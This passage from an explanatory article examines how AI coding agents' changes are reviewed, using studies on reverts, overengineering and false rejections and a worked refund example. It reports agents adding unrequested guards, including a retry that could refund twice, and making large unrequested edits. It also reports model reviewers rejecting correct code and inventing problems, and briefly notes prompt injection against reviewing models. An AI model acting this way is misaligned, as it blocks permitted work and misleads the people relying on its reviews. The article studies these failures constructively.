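Now Codex looks slightly worse. The ranking could change again if the unexplained rejections, about a third of each agent's total, were explained. Across all agents, 35.7% of the inspected rejections were clear failures, 31.2% had to do with the project's workflow, and 33.1% had no visible reason.

Acceptance is also weak evidence of code quality. Peralta and colleagues also inspected 364 merged pull requests, bringing the total to 717. In 79% of the merged ones, they saw no sign that a reviewer had requested or made corrections. This could mean that the code was good or that nobody read it closely. In 15%, reviewers asked for revisions or changed the code themselves, often to add missing tests or follow the project's conventions.

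### Changes that developers undo

A revert is a commit that undoes an earlier one. It is better evidence of a problem than a rejection, because someone made the effort to remove the code. *When AI Code Doesn’t Stick* (Oukay, Begoug and colleagues, 2026) found at least one revert in 2.66% of 33,580 pull requests by agents. The share ranged from 0.7% for Codex to 7.6% for GitHub Copilot.

The researchers then read 500 of the reverting commits to find out why the changes were reverted. The largest category was unintended side effects and overengineering (22.3%), followed by incorrect behaviour (22.1%), code quality (17.7%) and problems with outside packages (12.5%). Overengineering means building more than the task needs, like the three tax classes in the marketplace. Because the category also includes side effects, overengineering's own share could be anything up to 22.3%.

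According to *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human ones, while the revert rate for another agent, OpenHands, was 34% higher than for people. A low revert rate is weak evidence that an agent adds few needless checks, because most such checks break nothing and nobody has an urgent reason to remove them.

### Existing code outside the diff

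Reviewers also know things about a project that the diff doesn't show. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) describes a pull request in which an agent had edited `swapParent.ts`. The reviewer's whole comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function." That function already existed in a file the agent hadn't touched.

To find out how common such comments are, Farrag wrote a program that looked up the names in 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests. In 6.5% of the comments, a name matched existing code or another file outside the change. When it looked up the same names in unrelated projects of similar size, only 1.1% to 1.4% of comments had a match, so few of the matches are coincidences. The program misses many references, and correcting for its estimated errors raises the share to about 9%.

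These comments were more common in larger projects. Each tenfold increase in the number of code files multiplied the odds of one by 1.35, though most of the rise was between small and mid-sized projects. The pattern was similar for human pull requests. Farrag expected agents to need more such pointers than people, because an agent sees only part of a large project, but the evidence for a difference between agents and people depended on the statistical model. Larger projects may simply contain more code worth mentioning.

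Knowing the rest of the project matters when reviewing anyone's code. It matters especially for defensive checks, because the code that makes a check unnecessary is often in another file.

### Reviewing a 25-line change

Suppose the marketplace lets sellers refund whole orders, and the user asks an agent to let them refund part of an order instead. The request adds that the old refund form can stop working. The agent submits this new file, `marketplace/web/refunds.py`:

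```diff
+from marketplace.payments.bank import BankTimeout, send_refund
+from marketplace.payments.orders import order_total
+from marketplace.web.errors import BadRequest
+from marketplace.web.pages import show_page
+
+def refundable(order):
+    """Return how much of an order the seller can still refund."""
+    return order_total(order) - order.refunded
+
+def refund(order, form):
+    if order is None:
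+        return show_page("no_order")
+    if "refund" in form:
+        form = {"amount": form["refund"]}
+    try:
+        pence = int(form["amount"])
+    except (KeyError, ValueError):
+        raise BadRequest("Enter the refund as a whole number of pence.")
+    if not 0 < pence <= refundable(order):
+        raise BadRequest("The refund must be between 1p and the amount left.")
+    try:
+        send_refund(order, pence)
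+    except BankTimeout:
+        send_refund(order, pence)
+    return show_page("refund_sent")
```

All five guards in the code look sensible. For each one, the reviewer asks what failure it stops, who could cause that failure, what already handles it, and which test reaches the guard.

| Guard | Failure it stops | Who could cause it | What already handles it | Test that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
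| `order is None` | A missing order | Nobody | The website, which loads the order first | Only a direct call with `None` |
| `"refund" in form` | A request from the old form | A seller with the old page open | The user has accepted this failure | One that the agent added |
| `int(...)` in a try block | Text or an empty field | Any seller | Nothing | One that submits "ten" |
| `0 < pence <= ...` | A negative or excessive refund | Any seller | Nothing | One that submits a penny too much |
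| Second `send_refund` | A bank that doesn't answer | The bank | Retries inside `send_refund` | None |

The two checks on the amount are necessary, because the form is a trust boundary. The other three guards should go.

To see that `order` can't be missing, the reviewer has to open the code that calls `refund`. That code loads the order, confirms that it belongs to the seller, and shows a "not found" page if either step fails.

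The guard for the old form stops a real failure, but the user has decided to accept that failure. Without the guard, a seller who submits the old form gets the message asking for a whole number of pence. The agent's test for the old form should go too, because a test that reaches a guard shows only that the guard works, not that anyone needs it.

The extra retry can refund a buyer twice. `send_refund` already repeats a request that times out, using the same reference number each time so that the bank can ignore duplicates. The agent's second call uses a new reference number, so if the bank made the first payment but its reply got lost, the bank pays again.

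`refundable` is correct, but it belongs in the `payments` layer instead of `web` because it calculates an amount of money. The import test from the section on design still passes, because `web` is allowed to import from `payments`. But the code for monthly payments can't import from `web`, so an agent that needs the same amount there will probably write the function again. A useful review comment includes the destination: "Move `refundable` to `payments/orders.py`, next to `order_total`."

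After these changes, 14 of the 25 lines remain in the file. A type checker could have flagged the first guard if `order` had a suitable type. The reviewer needed the user's request or knowledge of other files to find the other problems, so a reviewer with only the diff would probably have approved them all.

### The case for leaving review to models

Few people have time to review every change this carefully. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that they should stop reviewing most changes. He says agents can now find defects, enforce conventions and explain changes to the team at lower cost than people, who at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on reviews. He also argues that requiring people to review agents' code will not work, because agents produce changes faster than people can read them, so reviewers approve whatever looks plausible and passes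 the tests. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which a named person is legally responsible.

Monperrus considers five objections:

- Models may approve a defect without expressing any doubt. He proposes having several independent agents review each change and requiring them to agree.
- A model may overlook the same security flaws that it tends to write. He would use models that specialise in security.
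- An attacker can hide instructions to the reviewing model in the code. He acknowledges that this problem has no complete solution.
- Judging whether a change fits the architecture takes human judgment. He replies that design documents and separate architecture reviews are better places for this, since people rarely discuss architecture in pull requests anyway.
- Someone has to be accountable for ethical consequences. He would deal with these when setting requirements and by monitoring the finished software, and refer risky changes to a person.

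The reply about architecture works for big decisions, but not for `refundable`. No design document would mention such a small function, and a reviewer would notice that it is in the wrong place only by comparing the change with the rest of the project. A reviewing agent with access to the repository could also make that comparison. Whether agents can replace human reviewers therefore depends largely on how well they review, and Monperrus presents no new experiment on this.

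*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested review agents on 174 pull requests, each of which had introduced a bug that developers later fixed. The researchers used the Git history to trace each bug to its pull request. The best agents, based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, although the judges counted 78% of its comments as useful.

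Pereira and colleagues conclude that agents should assist human reviewers, not decide what gets merged. But the projects had merged every pull request in the benchmark, so the agents found a third of the defects that people had let through. The benchmark can't show what share of all defects people catch, because it leaves out those that human reviewers caught before merging. It also doesn't cover the newest models.

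### Correct code that models reject

A reviewer can also object to correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models to judge whether a short program, either correct or faulty, met its description, without running it. One prompt asked only for a verdict, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for a verdict, an explanation and a corrected version. The table shows how often each model rejected correct code on HumanEval, one of the three problem sets.

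| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

Every model rejected more correct programs when it also had to fix them than when it gave only a verdict. With the longer prompt, the models also accepted fewer faulty programs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that share fell from 2.4% to 0.6%. But a real reviewer usually has to explain its objections and suggest changes, and the models raised the most false alarms when they had to do both.

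These are mostly old models, and some of the descriptions were loose enough that a strict reader could reasonably reject the official solution. Even so, the results are a problem for Monperrus's proposal to require several agents to agree. If three independent reviewers each rejected 36% of correct changes, all three would approve only about 26% of them (0.64³). Real models tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the share would be higher, but many correct changes would still be blocked.

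Jin and Chen reduced false rejections by testing the reviewer's own correction. Their program runs the original code and the corrected version on the same tests. It overrules the rejection if both pass and behave identically, since the correction was then unnecessary, or if the original passes and the correction fails. On HumanEval, this lowered the average rate of false rejections from 54.8% to 16.3%, but the number of faulty programs accepted rose slightly for most models.

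This method would work well for filtering out requests for needless guards. If a reviewing model asked for `if order is None`, adding the line would not change the result of any test that goes through the website, so the method would drop the request. However, it would also drop a request for a necessary guard if no test reached the failure, and projects often leave error handling untested.

### Whether a reviewing model would ask for more checks

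None of these studies measured how often a reviewing model requests a needless check, but several results suggest that this would happen. Jin and Chen classified 4,190 explanations for false rejections and found that 14.1% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the description. Smaller groups concerned extreme inputs, stricter input types and imagined crashes. The most common explanation, at 48.2%, was a supposed error in the program's logic, often without an example of an input that would go wrong.

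Repeated reviews raise more false alarms. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, planted five errors in each of 30 documents, ten of which were programs, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. On average, a single review found 2.64 of the five errors and raised 5.23 false alarms. When the reviewer asked the author questions, received answers and then reviewed the document again, it found 3.03 errors but raised 8.47 false alarms, 62% more than a single review.

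The second round alone added about nine false alarms for every new error it found. In one program, only one of its seven new findings was a planted error, and the others included matters of style, speculation about performance and hypothetical edge cases. Song suggests that a model under pressure to report something new starts to invent problems once it has found the easy ones. Some of the false alarms may have been real faults that Song hadn't planted, but the second round would be worthwhile only if a great many of them were.

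In a study by Pereira and colleagues, agents found more of the known defects when they criticised and revised their own reviews, and a larger share of their comments was useful. This result may differ from Song's because Song's reviewers had to look for further errors, while agents that revise a review can also delete weak comments.

But that study's definition of "useful" included suggestions about handling edge cases. A judge who didn't know that the website loads the order first could count an agent's suggestion to guard against a missing order as useful. A team that chose its reviewing agent by this score might choose one that suggests more defensive code.

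In the survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 39% of developers complained of too many comments from AI reviewers, and 32% attributed incorrect feedback to missing knowledge about the project.

A team can counter this by making the reviewing model justify each request. Jin and Chen recommend that the model cite the exact requirement the code violates and give a concrete input that produces the wrong result. To justify its request about the missing order, the model would have to name a page or function that calls `refund` without an order, and none does. The prompt should also ask which existing checks could be removed, and say that a review with no findings is acceptable.

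If the coding agent automatically carries out all of the reviewer's requests, each false alarm adds another unnecessary guard. The agent should be able to reject a request and explain why, but the reviewer then has to check that explanation against the code. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) found that models sometimes missed defects in longer reviews because they trusted the developer's claims.

### Having the agent simplify its own change

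Some programmers have the agent reread its diff and remove whatever the task doesn't need before anyone else looks at it. This takes little effort, and the agent already has the user's request and the repository. In the closest direct test, Goel and colleagues required models to justify their own code, and the models missed most of what was unneeded. Rereading the diff can therefore shorten the review, but the agent may also delete something necessary, as those models sometimes did.

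The agent will probably review its own changes slightly better in a new session. In an earlier experiment that Song describes, a model scored 28.6% on a combined measure of errors found and false alarms avoided when it reviewed its work in a fresh session, and 24.6% when it did so in the session that produced the work. One explanation is that a model with its earlier reasoning still in context tends to accept that reasoning again.

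A vague request to "clean up the code" is risky. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), a language model played a developer who repeatedly asked agents to refactor a project. The agents kept making large edits instead of stopping, and in large projects a single turn could change thousands of lines. More reasoning didn't help, and led to more cases in which agents removed features and wrote them again. A simplification pass therefore needs a narrow task and permission to change nothing:

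```text
Reread the diff and the original request. For each new check, fallback
and function, name the caller or input that needs it. If you can't find
one in the project, delete the code. Before you delete a check on data
from outside the program, show where the same data is checked earlier.
If a new function belongs next to existing code, move it there.
Change nothing outside the diff except for such moves.
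Changing nothing at all is a good result. Do this once, then run the tests.
```

Nobody has tested this wording. In the refund example, an agent that followed it would have to open the calling code and `send_refund`, where it could see that two of the guards are unnecessary. It would be able to tell from the original request whether the third is needed. It would keep the checks on the amount, because no earlier code checks what the seller typed.

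The tests run at the end should include those from earlier tasks, because deleting code can break behaviour that other code relies on. The pass doesn't replace an independent review. If the agent misunderstood the request the first time, it may well misunderstand it again and remove code that the user wanted.
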